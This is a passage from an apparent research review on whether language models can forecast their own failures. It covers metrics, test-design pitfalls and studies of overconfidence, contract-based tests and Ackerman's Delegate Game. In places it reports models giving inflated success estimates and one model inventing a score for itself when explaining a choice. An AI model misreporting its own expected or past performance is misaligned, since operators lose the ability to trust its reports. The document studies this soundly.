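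A stricter method is to limit the length of the reply. Yax and colleagues allowed five tokens, which is too few for a model to write out a long multiplication. In the distillation study, Kale allowed open models 32 tokens, which is enough for "It's Canberra, so 95%". His software keeps the first percentage and ignores any other text, so it would record that reply as an ordinary forecast of 95%. Limiting the reply to one token, such as yes or no, prevents the model from writing an answer before its forecast.

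Limiting the visible reply does not limit hidden reasoning. Many recent models reason at length before they reply, and Barkan and colleagues point out that a model can solve an entire programming task this way. They set the reasoning budget to zero to prevent this. The result then applies only to the model with its reasoning switched off, which may be worse at both solving and forecasting than the version people use. If the researcher switches reasoning back on for the answers, the forecasts and the answers come from different set-ups.

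Longer tasks need this precaution less. Barkan and colleagues left reasoning on when models repaired real software in up to 70 tool calls, which are actions such as opening a file or running a test. A model can hardly finish that work in its reasoning. But the researchers collected the first estimate after the first tool call, so strictly speaking, the model made it during the answer.

Where the reasoning is visible, researchers can check it for solutions. Moran and Whiting wrote a detector that looks for five features:

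- phrases that announce a result, such as "therefore" or "which gives"
- mathematical notation
- words for computation, such as "substitute" or "simplify"
- numbered steps
- a length of more than 120 words

The detector counts reasoning as an attempt to solve the problem if it has at least three of the five features. Its developers had no correct labels to test it against, so they read a sample of its decisions and judged whether the dividing line looked reasonable. The features suit algebra but would miss most leaked facts. For example, "The capital is Canberra, so yes" contains the whole answer but has none of the features. For factual questions, it would be better to search the reasoning for the answer the model later gives. Neither check works when the provider withholds the reasoning.

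Limiting the forecast to one token prevents the model from solving the question in writing, but no prompt can prevent it from recalling the answer silently. The model has processed the whole question by the time it produces its first token, and for a simple fact that may be enough to settle the answer. The reply is still a pre-answer forecast, but a good forecast about the capital of Australia may show only that the model had already retrieved "Canberra". A problem that takes many written steps is a cleaner test.

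### What counts as a failure when answers vary

If a model asked for the capital of Australia answers Canberra six times in ten and Sydney four times, the researcher has to decide whether to count the question as a failure. With one sampled answer, the result depends on chance. A majority rule counts the question as a success, because most of the answers are right. Averaging gives a failure rate of 0.4. Li and colleagues use an average over several sampled answers as the training target, while Yax and colleagues get the average directly from the probability the model assigns to the right option. Kale and Moran and Whiting take one answer at temperature zero.

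When each run counts separately, variable answers limit what any forecaster can achieve. Suppose a model gets half of 1,000 questions wrong 10% of the time and the other half wrong 60% of the time, and answers each question once. On average the results are:

| | Easier half | Harder half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50 | 300 | 350 |
| Correct | 450 | 200 | 650 |

A perfect forecaster assigns exactly these probabilities and flags the harder half. Its error recall is 300 / 350 ≈ 86%, its precision is 300 / 500 = 60%, and its false-alarm rate is 200 / 650 ≈ 31%. Its AUROC is only 0.77. It can't predict the outcome of a single draw, so it could catch the other 50 errors only by flagging every question. An error recall of 80% at the same false-alarm rate would therefore be close to the best possible result on this test, although it looks mediocre compared with 100%.

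Averaging over many runs makes these figures more stable but leaves the ceiling where it is. Each question then contributes its failure rate:

error recall = sum of failure rates on flagged questions / sum of failure rates on all questions.

For the perfect forecaster this is again 300 / 350. A majority rule removes the ceiling on recall by changing what counts as a failure. If a question is a failure when most runs are wrong, every question in the harder half is a failure and every question in the easier half is a success, so the same flags score 100% recall with no false alarms. But the forecaster hasn't improved, and a user who gets one answer per question will still see the 50 errors it missed.

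The word "majority" also needs a definition. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, Canberra, 40% of the time, Sydney 35% and Melbourne 25%. Most of its runs are wrong, but a vote among them would pick Canberra, and so would the model every time at temperature zero. The right rule depends on how people will use the model. A test for a system that takes a vote should score the vote, and a test for a chatbot that samples one answer should score single answers.

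A test that scores single answers should also estimate the ceiling, the highest score a forecast could reach. One way is to run each question ten times, rank the questions by how often the model failed in the first five runs, and measure how well that ranking predicts errors in the other five. This slightly understates the ceiling because five runs give only a rough failure rate, but it is a fairer target than 100%.

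Forecasts can vary too. Moran and Whiting acknowledge that a single yes or no at temperature zero may hide a preference so slight that repeated sampling would often reverse it. In a follow-up, they asked for the same forecast 20 times at a high temperature and used the share of yes replies as a graded measure of confidence. Researchers can then compare several cut-offs, though the averaged forecast may be better than the single forecast a user would see.

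### Flagged questions still need answers

If a model may decline the questions it flags, the researcher can't fill in half of the two-by-two table. For the invented model, the researcher would see 160 errors and 780 correct answers among the unflagged questions, but no results for the other 60. Its error recall could be anywhere from 0%, if it would have answered all 60 correctly, to 27%, if it would have got them all wrong. The researcher can't calculate the actual figure without requiring the model to answer the flagged questions.

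Barkan and colleagues faced this problem with their contracts, which paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, because a model attempted a task only if it accepted the contract. They could still score its forecasts on the contracts it declined because they measured separately whether it could do each task. A test of refusals can use the same design. The model declines in one conversation and attempts the same question in another, where the refusal can't influence it.

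A model forced to answer may still reply "I don't know", which is not a false statement but doesn't answer the question. The researcher should decide in advance whether this counts as an error, instruct the model to give its best guess, and report how many such replies remain. Multiple-choice questions make guesses easy to obtain, but some guesses will be correct by chance. If the model knows nothing about 60 flagged questions with four options each, it will still get about 15 right, and these will count as false alarms.

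### Replies that software cannot read

A forecast can also be lost when the software can't find it in the reply. Yax and colleagues record a forecast only if the reply contains exactly one number followed by a percent sign. Kale's rule of taking the first percentage loses fewer replies but can misread some. For example, "There is a 20% chance that I fail" would be recorded as 20% confidence. Moran and Whiting excluded a model from a whole test if it couldn't consistently follow the required format.

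Dropping unreadable replies is safe only if they have nothing to do with errors, and a model may well ramble more on hard questions. Suppose 50 of the invented model's 1,000 forecasts are unreadable, none of them among its 60 flags, and it then gets 30 of those 50 questions wrong. Recall depends on what the researcher does with them:

| Treatment of the 50 unreadable replies | Error recall | False-alarm rate |
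|---|---|---|
| Count as not flagged | 20% | 2.5% |
| Drop | 24% | 2.6% |
| Count as flagged | 35% | 5.0% |

The first row is the best default, because the user received no warning. If an operator treats an unreadable forecast as a warning, the third row applies, including its false alarms. In either case, the report should give the number of unreadable replies. Restricting what the model can reply makes unreadable replies rarer. For judgements of finished answers, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain", which convert to probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95. The same scale would work before an answer, although it allows no cut-offs between its ten values.

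Grading by exact match may also mark a correct answer such as "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory" wrong, and this would then count as an error that the model failed to predict. Moran and Whiting instead used a language model to judge whether answers to factual questions matched the reference in meaning. They warn that many published tests contain ambiguous or unanswerable questions.

### How many errors a test needs

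How closely a test can estimate error recall depends on the number of errors, however many questions the model answered. If a model makes 10 errors and flagged 3, its recall in the test is 30%. The 95% interval, by Wilson's method for proportions, runs from about 11% to 60%. The more cautious Clopper–Pearson method, which Barkan and colleagues used for the rates at which models accepted contracts, gives about 7% to 65%. More errors narrow the interval slowly:

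| Errors | Flagged | 95% interval for error recall | Questions needed if 20% are wrong | Questions needed if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% to 60% | 50 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 30 | 22% to 40% | 500 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 27% to 33% | 5,000 | 100,000 |

Tests of ordinary size are therefore too small for a model that gets nearly every question right. A model that failed 1% of the time would make about 11 errors on the 1,140 programming tasks. Kale's sets in *Beyond Calibration* range from 201 to 750 questions, and at that rate would yield between two and eight errors. A model that flagged none of 10 errors could have a true recall as high as 28%, and one that flagged six of 10 could have a true recall as low as 31%, so even these two results barely separate the models. The false-alarm rate would be very precise, since it rests on hundreds of correct answers, and might make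 the whole report look more accurate than it is.

Kale computed his intervals by bootstrap, drawing many new samples from the results and recalculating the score each time. This works poorly for recall when errors are few. If the model flagged none of its 10 errors, every new sample gives a recall of zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point even though the uncertainty is large.

The figure for confident errors is the least precise, because it is based on only some of the errors. For the invented model's 5%, the interval runs from about 2% to 12%.

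Faulty marking distorts measured recall more as real errors become rarer. Suppose a model gets 10 of 1,000 questions wrong, and mistakes in the answer key cause 10 correct answers to be marked wrong as well. If the model flagged 6 of its real errors and none of the false ones, its true recall is 60%, but its measured recall is 6 out of 20, or 30%. For a model this strong, someone should check every recorded error by hand, which is feasible when there are only 20.

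Running each question repeatedly to get more errors helps less than it seems to. Ten wrong answers to one question are not independent, so the interval should reflect the number of different questions. Harder questions produce errors quickly, but the model may foresee those more easily than its rare errors on easy questions.

Researchers can also select questions after the model has answered them. In the distillation study, Kale built sets in which neither correct nor wrong answers made up more than 65%. If the selection within each group is random, error recall and the false-alarm rate carry over to the full set, but precision has to be recalculated using the true error rate. This method reduces the number of forecasts needed, but at an error rate of 1%, finding 100 errors still takes about 10,000 answered questions. If answers vary from run to run, the researcher must also keep the original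 ones, because many questions the model got wrong the first time will come out right the second time.

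## What do models say when asked whether they will succeed?

Models not trained to forecast usually overestimate how often they will succeed. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where tests determine whether the work succeeded. The forecasts there have two separate weaknesses. They distinguish poorly between tasks the model will pass and tasks it will fail (poor discrimination), and their average is higher than the model's actual success rate (overconfidence).

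### Forecasts for single programming tasks

In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Barkan and colleagues asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python tasks in a single attempt. They told the models not to solve the problem and to reply only with a percentage. They added that the model might have to solve the problem later, and that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". The researchers wanted careful estimates, but they avoided telling the models outright to be less confident.

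Barkan and colleagues tested models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. The newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from the autumn of 2025. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still gave somewhat higher forecasts to the tasks they could solve, with an AUROC above the 0.5 expected from chance. The paper reports average forecasts and AUROC but not how many failures had forecasts below a cut-off, so error recall cannot be calculated from these results.

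The researchers ranked the models in each family by general ability, measured by their average score on four tests of coding and knowledge. Neither overconfidence nor AUROC improved with ability among the Llama and GPT models. But among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as ability rose, and AUROC appeared to improve too.

The apparent rise in AUROC is the more interesting part of this exception. Overconfidence is a forecast minus a success rate, so a model that always forecast 90% would become less overconfident just by solving more tasks. AUROC doesn't have this problem. But most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models, so they were improving from a low start. The trend is also based on only a handful of models from one company.

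### Nine contracts, with the failures in view

A model might forecast better if it could see its own record. Barkan and colleagues tested this with their nine contracts, each of which could earn or lose the model a dollar. They drew the tasks from a pool of 271 that every model had solved and a pool of 193 that every model had failed, adjusting the pools slightly for the two newest models. They used all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks. In each reply, the model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined the contract. They told the model in the prompt that failing on an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence and that it should be choosier in future.

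The profits say more about error recall than the forecasts do. Treat a declined contract as a failure flag, with r again for error recall and f for the false-alarm rate. Half the contracts are solvable, so

average profit per contract = ½(1 − f) − ½(1 − r) = ½(r − f).

Perfect foresight would therefore earn 50 cents a contract.

GPT-4.1's earnings stayed near zero from the first contract to the last. By this calculation, it declined contracts it would have failed barely more often than contracts it could have completed. Its forecasts and acceptance rate changed little as the failures accumulated.

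Claude Sonnet 3.5 did better. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of what it was offered, the right proportion, and its profits rose. Its AUROC had not improved, but it had become more willing to decline, which can raise r − f by itself. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, with only slight gains in AUROC. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, and several smaller models became worse at ranking tasks as the conversation grew.

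Every model's average forecast stayed above 50% to the end, although half the contracts were unsolvable. Sonnet 3.5 still declined half of them. With equal stakes, a cut-off of 50% maximises average profit, but all the models were risk-averse and used a higher one, so a small drop in stated confidence could push many contracts below it.

Barkan and colleagues found that nearly all of each model's decisions could be explained by whether its stated probability of success was above or below a cut-off. They concluded that the models decided sensibly given their estimates, but that the estimates were too high. This is some evidence that models act on the probabilities they state. The evidence would be stronger if the probability and the decision had come from separate conversations, since each model may have chosen the decision to fit the probability it had just written.

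The two pools also make success easier to predict than in ordinary work, because they leave out 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed. A model can identify a task that every model fails from its difficulty alone, without any information about its own abilities.

### Estimates that change as the work proceeds

On longer tasks, a model can see how its work is turning out, so Barkan and colleagues expected its estimates to improve. They gave ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, 499 repair jobs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in published software. Each model estimated its chance of success after every tool call and again after submitting the repair. They told the models in the prompt that accurate estimates mattered more than the repair.

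For most models, the estimates did not improve as expected. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. For four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, the final estimates ranked successes above failures significantly better than the estimates made after the first tool call. The Sonnet models improved at this ranking at first, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but they got worse as it slowly rose on tasks they were failing too. Several of them recovered when the prompt asked them to look back at what they had submitted. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

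In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied the same question with GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from around the end of 2025. They took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection in which a correct solution changes an average of 107 lines of code across about four files. One agent (a model equipped with tools) attempted each task, and separate agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success.

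The agent that gave the early forecast could read and search the code but could not change or run it. It therefore had more information than the question alone provides, and it could have planned a repair in its reasoning before it replied. Other agents saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the record of the work. Another agent reviewed the finished repair, and the last was told to look for bugs in it. The table gives the average estimate at each stage, with AUROC in brackets.

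| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three-quarters of the way | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After, ordinary review | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
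| After, hunting for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

The models' average forecasts before starting work were 35 to 77 points too high. The forecasts were also weak at best at discriminating between tasks the models would complete and tasks they would fail. GPT's discrimination score was 0.62, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.75, and the interval for Claude's score was 0.49 to 0.78. With 100 tasks, neither result is clearly better than guessing.

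Averages and AUROC alone would not give error recall, but Kaddour and colleagues also report how often the models agreed, and this sets a ceiling on it. Gemini's early forecasts averaged 99%, so no more than two of its 100 can have been below 50%. On 87 tasks, all three models' early forecasts fell on the same side of 50%. At least 85 of these agreements must therefore have been predictions of success, which leaves GPT and Claude with no more than 15 failure flags each. Even if every flag had been right, error recall at a 50% cut-off would have been at most:

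- 15 / 65 ≈ 23% for GPT-5.2-Codex
- 2 / 78 ≈ 3% for Gemini 3 Pro
- 15 / 73 ≈ 21% for Claude Opus 4.5

These are calculations, not figures from the study, and they assume that every task was included in both counts. The real values are probably lower, since the model will have flagged some tasks that it then solved. An operator relying on these forecasts would have had no warning of at least three-quarters of the failures.

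If any estimate below 70% counts as a flag, error recall rises to 38%, because 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher across all the models and kinds of estimate. The same calculation gives 28% for the ordinary reviews and 55% for the bug hunts. The study doesn't report the false-alarm rate at this cut-off, but 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%, so the rate must be at least 11% and is probably a good deal higher.

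Hunting for bugs apparently doesn't help GPT recognise failure, despite the jump from 28% to 55%. The new prompt lowered GPT's estimates by 12 points on failed tasks and 11 on solved ones, so it mostly made GPT more likely to flag any task, whether or not it had failed. Gemini lowered its estimates by 18 points on failed tasks and 5 on solved ones, and Claude by 16 and 8. Larger drops on failed tasks are the desired pattern, but neither model's difference was statistically significant. The bug hunts also cost more than twice as much as ordinary reviews.

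Kaddour and colleagues cut the calibration error of GPT's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01 by refitting its probability estimates to its actual record. The bug hunt only reduced the error to 0.30. But refitting does not improve discrimination, because it leaves the order of the tasks unchanged.

In all three models, the early forecasts had a slightly higher AUROC than the ordinary reviews, even though the reviewers could see the finished repair. The differences are too small to be significant, but one case suggests they may arise because a plausible repair distracts the reviewer from its most likely flaw. The task was to add support for a new dark-mode setting to a web browser. The early forecast gave a 45% chance of success, and the agent said the main risk was that it didn't know the exact name of an internal setting. The reviewer found the code sensible and gave it an 82% chance of success,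 but the repair failed.

Confidence fell as the models worked, most sharply in Claude, whose estimates dropped from 58% to 17%, ending below its actual success rate. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet" and consider it uninformative, because confidence fell on successes and failures alike. Claude's fell slightly further on the tasks it solved. Gemini fits this description less well, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but it solved only 22 tasks, so the rise could be luck.

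The Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, while Opus 4.5 became less confident. The models and tasks differed, but a more basic difference was who gave the estimate. Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the task, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent, which read an unfinished record under a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion. Whether confidence rises or falls during a task may depend as much on who gives the estimate, and under what prompt, as on the model doing the task.

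### Could anyone know the answer?

Programming tests don't show whether better forecasts were possible, because a task may contain no sign that a model will fail it. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) provide a useful comparison in *SciPredict*, where they put the same questions to models and human experts. They collected 405 experiments in physics, biology and chemistry from papers published after March 2025, described each set-up, and asked for the result. Fifteen models answered without web access, the newest being GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The experts answered questions in their own subfields.

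Each prediction came with three ratings from 1 to 5, for confidence, difficulty and feasibility. A feasibility rating of 1 meant nobody could answer without running the experiment, and a 5 meant reasoning would very likely be enough. The ratings were given with the predictions, so they aren't strictly pre-answer forecasts. The feasibility rating is still close to a pre-answer forecast, because it concerns the question rather than the particular answer.

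The models got between 14% and 26% of the questions right, and the experts about 20%. The experts' feasibility ratings predicted their accuracy much better than the models' ratings did. Experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they gave the lowest rating and about 80% of the time on those they gave the highest, while the models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

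Error recall can't be calculated from accuracy at each rating alone. But if a model is equally accurate at every rating, any cut-off flags the same share of its errors as of its correct answers, which is no better than flagging at random.

Lower average confidence doesn't solve this. Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B had an average confidence of 4.7 and got 17% of its predictions right. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.3, not far above the experts' 3.0, and got 23% right. Lower ratings are useful only if a model gives them to questions it is likely to get wrong, and Sehwag and colleagues found only weak and inconsistent relations between the models' ratings and their accuracy. When the researchers supplied background facts that experts had selected, accuracy rose by about three points on average, but confidence stayed roughly the same.

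The experts' ratings also predicted the models' results, with models doing better on questions the experts considered feasible than on those they considered difficult. The questions therefore contained signs of where the models would fail, which people with the right training could detect but the models' own ratings mostly didn't reflect.

### Asking a model to anticipate its own behaviour

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) uses three tests to measure how well 15 models predict their own responses, a broader task than forecasting success. A language model cannot run itself on a prompt to see what it would reply, so it has to estimate. The models are older than those in the other studies, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini among the newest.

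In one test, a model lists five words it associates with a given word. In a separate conversation, it has to identify which of several options were on its list. o4-mini scored highest, at 63%. Models selected far too many of the options, most of which they had not listed.

Another test asks whether the model will answer a request or refuse it, using about 1,000 harmless and harmful requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted its own behaviour correctly only 32% of the time. In nearly all the models, most of the mistakes were predictions of a refusal followed by an answer. (Replies in the wrong format counted as mistakes, which may explain part of a score below 50%.)

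In the test closest to forecasting error, Ezra and colleagues give a model four exam questions with their answers and ask it to rank the questions from easiest to hardest for itself. The model then answers each question separately. A question it gets right counts as easier than one it gets wrong, and if two questions have the same outcome, the one with the shorter reply counts as easier. The larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and the smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Four reasoning models averaged 68.3%, about the same as the 68.7% average for four models without reasoning.

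Even this test mostly measures whether models can predict reply length. The reasoning models answered 88.2% of the questions correctly. If right and wrong answers were distributed at random, only 2 × 0.882 × 0.118 ≈ 21% of pairs would contain one of each. In the other 79%, the model is predicting which reply will be longer. Error recall can't be calculated from a single accuracy figure that combines both kinds of pairs.

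Ezra and colleagues also asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong, and to supply the correct answer. Nearly all the models wrote questions they could answer easily. A small Llama model wrote one about the capital of France and explained that it might pick Berlin by mistake, but it answered correctly when asked directly. The request is awkward because a model that can supply the right answer can usually give it again, though the researchers point out that a question about a random choice would have worked. The models predicted failures that did not happen, whereas on programming tasks they did the opposite. When a prompt presupposes failure, models seem to predict failure, but no more accurately.

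None of these four studies tested a model released in the second half of 2026. Given the Claude trend, the levels of overconfidence they found may not hold for current models.

### Why are the forecasts too high?

Many people suspect that developers train and score models in a way that rewards always answering. On a test that counts only correct answers, an attempt with probability p of success scores p on average and declining scores zero, so attempting is better whenever p is above zero. A model selected for its score on such tests therefore gains nothing by admitting that it will fail.

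This explains why models seldom decline better than it explains why they forecast 70% when the truth is 35%. Ordinary tests don't score the forecast, so a habit of answering confidently would have to carry over to questions about the answer. The contracts are also evidence against the simplest version of the theory. Wrong answers cost money in the contracts, and the models responded by declining when their stated probability was low enough, but the stated probabilities were still too high. If incentives caused this overconfidence, they must have done so during training. Comparing the same model before and after that training could test this, but Barkan, Kaddour and their colleagues tested only finished models.

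The tests may also partly explain why the forecasts are too high. A benchmark on which models solve everything is of little use, so developers look for tasks that models often fail. Leading models solve between 23% and 44% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. A forecast of 70% might be about right for programmers' usual requests and too high only for tasks this hard. But the forecasts were still too high when Barkan and colleagues told the models that some of the contracts were very challenging and that a repair job might be impossible. Some recorded failures could also be correct solutions that the tests wrongly rejected, though it would take a great many of these to explain a gap of 35 points or more.

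Models may also lack a record of their own results, because little of a model's training text concerns how often that particular model succeeds. The contracts supplied such a record, but all the models remained overconfident. They may still have learned from it, since eight results should move a confident forecaster only modestly. Suppose a forecaster starts at 80% and gives this belief the weight of 20 earlier tasks. After four successes and four failures, it should move to (16 + 4) / 28 ≈ 71%, still far above the 50% success rate it observed. This explanation fits GPT-4.1 less well, because its forecasts barely moved even though the prompt included an explanation of what a failure meant.

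The reasons models give for their forecasts suggest that they may judge how promising a task looks without accounting for all the ways it can go wrong. Kaddour and colleagues quote an agent that forecast a 72% chance of success for a repair that later failed. The agent had explained that the issue was clear, the error message pointed straight to the problem, and the fix followed existing patterns in the code. These are better reasons to think that it understood the task than to think that every part of the solution would work. If a repair takes ten independent steps and each has a 90% chance of being right, the whole repair has a chance of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%. A model that doesn't account for this will be overconfident about long tasks in particular. None of the studies tested this explanation directly. The instruction to hunt for bugs lowered all three models' estimates, which fits this explanation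 but also fits a general tendency to follow the tone of a prompt.

Models may be overconfident in estimates made after the answer because they favour their own work. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini judge each other's repairs as well as their own. GPT rated its own repairs 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's repairs higher, by 19 points. GPT's repairs did succeed more often in the main experiment, so part of the preference was deserved. The judges were overconfident in every combination of judge and repairer, so self-preference can't be the main cause.

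Finally, some models may avoid giving low numbers. Kaddour and colleagues suspect this of Gemini, whose average forecast was 99%. Moran and Whiting's 20 models likewise differed mainly in how readily they predicted failure. An operator can correct for this tendency by raising the cut-off, but that would help little with Gemini, because its forecasts barely distinguish failures from successes (AUROC 0.53). Incentives, hard tests and the avoidance of low numbers could all explain why a model's forecasts are too high on average. They don't explain why its forecasts are almost as high when it fails as when it succeeds, which keeps error recall low once false alarms are limited.

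## Do models act as if they could foresee their errors?

A model can state 90% confidence on every question without affecting its score. If it must choose between answering and handing the question to someone else, it loses points for a bad choice, so its choices may reflect a forecast that its stated numbers don't. Barkan and colleagues' programming contracts also tested choices, but the models wrote down a probability just before each one. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested choices without asking for a probability. He argues against relying on language models' self-reports, because the models have learned from a huge amount of human writing and can produce convincing introspection from memory.

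Ackerman borrowed a method from psychologists who study animals, which can't report their confidence either. The psychologists give an animal a perception or memory task with easy and hard trials, and let it opt out when it is uncertain. An animal that mostly opts out of trials it would have failed has in effect predicted its failures.

### How the Delegate Game works

Ackerman's Delegate Game has four steps:

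1. The model answers every question in a baseline test, with no teammate to pass it to.
2. The game prompt shows the model 50 other questions from the same collection, with its own baseline answers and a mark for each of its teammate's answers. The teammate is simulated, so Ackerman decides how often it is right.
3. For each new question, the model either answers or delegates to the teammate. Its goal is to maximise the number of questions the team gets right.
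4. Ackerman compares the model's choices with its baseline results. The main score is the correlation between choosing to answer and having been right at baseline, after he removes what the question's surface features can explain.

He used 447 graduate-level science questions from GPQA and 500 factual questions from SimpleQA. GPQA is multiple-choice and SimpleQA is short-answer, so he also made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. This let him separate the effect of the type of question from the effect of the format.

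Delegating a question flags it as a likely failure, but the cut-off depends on the teammate. If the teammate is right with probability t and the model with probability p, the model should delegate when p is below t. For example, if the teammate is right 40% of the time and the model has a 45% chance of being right, the model should answer, even though it will probably be wrong. A model that plays this game well can therefore have low error recall.

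With r for error recall, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the error base rate, the team's gain over a model that answers everything is

gain = t × r × b − (1 − t) × f × (1 − b).

The first term counts errors that the teammate corrects, and the second counts correct answers that the teammate replaces with wrong ones. If the model and the teammate are each right half the time, the gain is (r − f) / 4, so a model with a recall 20 points above its false-alarm rate adds five points to the team's accuracy.

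### What the models did

Ackerman tested 17 models, the newest from August 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team outscored both of its members on any set of questions. The margin was 5.4 points on the multiple-choice version of the science questions and 8.6 points on the short-answer version of the factual questions. In most cases, the team did substantially worse than its better member.

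The correlations were more encouraging but still weak. Many models delegated more often on questions they had got wrong at baseline, even after the controls. The highest correlation for any model on any set was 0.3, and few models showed the effect on all four sets. Newer and more capable models generally did better.

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, an earlier report on the game, had suggested that the type of question and its format mattered a great deal. Eight of 11 models raised their accuracy by delegating on the multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on the short-answer factual ones. One might expect the opposite, since people would probably find it easier to tell at a glance whether they know a fact than whether they can solve a problem. Several models that failed on the factual questions succeeded when they could see the options.

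Most of the difference disappeared when Ackerman measured correlations instead of accuracy gains. In the later study, he found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions (p = 0.32) or between multiple-choice and short-answer questions (p = 0.08). The accuracy gains had been misleading for two reasons. Some models delegated far too much or too little, which can hide an ability to pick out errors. Models also changed some of their answers between the baseline and the game. In the later study, they did so on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer.

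For multiple-choice questions, Ackerman could also use the entropy of the model's baseline answer probabilities, which is high when probability is spread across several options. Most of the models with available probabilities delegated more when entropy had been high, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 in the best case. Delegation correlated less strongly with correctness because the probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75. Even a model that followed them exactly would often answer when it should have delegated. The test worked less well on models that reasoned first, since they were nearly certain of their final answer on almost every question.

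### Delegating too much or too little

A correlation doesn't reveal how many errors a model caught. For yes-or-no choices, before any controls, it equals

(r − f) × √[b(1 − b) / D(1 − D)],

where D is the share of questions delegated. The highest uncontrolled correlation in the earlier report was 0.32. If a model gets half its questions wrong and delegates half, that corresponds to an error recall of 66% and a false-alarm rate of 34%. The invented model from earlier in this report, which flagged only 6% of its questions, has a correlation of 0.29 with a recall of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. Two models with almost the same correlation can therefore miss very different numbers of errors.

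A model that delegates too much has high recall but many false alarms, and the reverse is true of one that delegates too little. Ackerman measures this bias by weighting missed errors by t and false alarms by 1 − t, as in the formula for the team's gain. He calls missed errors "false positives" and false alarms "false negatives" because he treats answering as the positive choice. In the earlier report, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too little.

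In the later study, OpenAI's models were almost always too reluctant to delegate. Some models hesitated even when the teammate had got all 50 questions right and the obvious strategy was to hand over every question. Nearly all the models delegated more to better teammates, so they were taking the teammate's record into account. Ackerman suspects that the later stages of training, which shape how a chatbot behaves, make some models unwilling to hand questions over. Such a model will have low error recall in this game however well it can foresee its errors.

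### Confidence, or questions that look hard?

Ackerman interprets his results as evidence of limited metacognition, meaning that models have some internal signal of confidence and can act on it. Another possible explanation is that models delegate questions that look hard. To account for this, he controlled for subject, question length, answer type and, for GPQA, human difficulty ratings. For models whose probabilities are available, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

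These features often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own baseline results did. But nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with better performance, so in those cases the models were delegating kinds of questions they were relatively good at. For example, several models delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on those at baseline.

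Part of the correlation might also arise without any forecast. In the game, the reply that delegates competes with the possible answers for probability. If the model has no strong answer, the probability is spread thinly over the options, and "delegate" can become the most likely reply for that reason alone. To test this, Ackerman ran a version in which some of the more successful models first replied only "answer" or "delegate", and saw the question again if they chose to answer. The correlation with entropy shrank but mostly remained, so competition between replies can't fully explain it.

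Ackerman also asked the models how confident they were of getting each question right, and compared their answers with their choices to delegate. In most comparisons, delegation followed entropy more closely than stated confidence did, and followed the surface features less closely. This is the best support for testing choices, although the controls can only remove the effects of features he measured.

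Some models' explanations for their choices were much less reliable. Claude Opus 4.1 could track its teammate's score reasonably well, but it had seen no marks for its own answers and sometimes made up a score for itself. In one reply it claimed to have got 22% right and delegated, and in another it claimed 64% and answered.

### Changing a model's confidence from the inside

Correlations can't establish that confidence causes a model to decline. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested for a causal effect by intervening in a model's activations (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, 2026). They started with 1,000 factual questions, each with four options. Each model first had to answer all of them, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. They then added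 a fifth option, to abstain. Their prompt warned, falsely, that some questions might have no correct answer, and said it was better to be safe than sorry.

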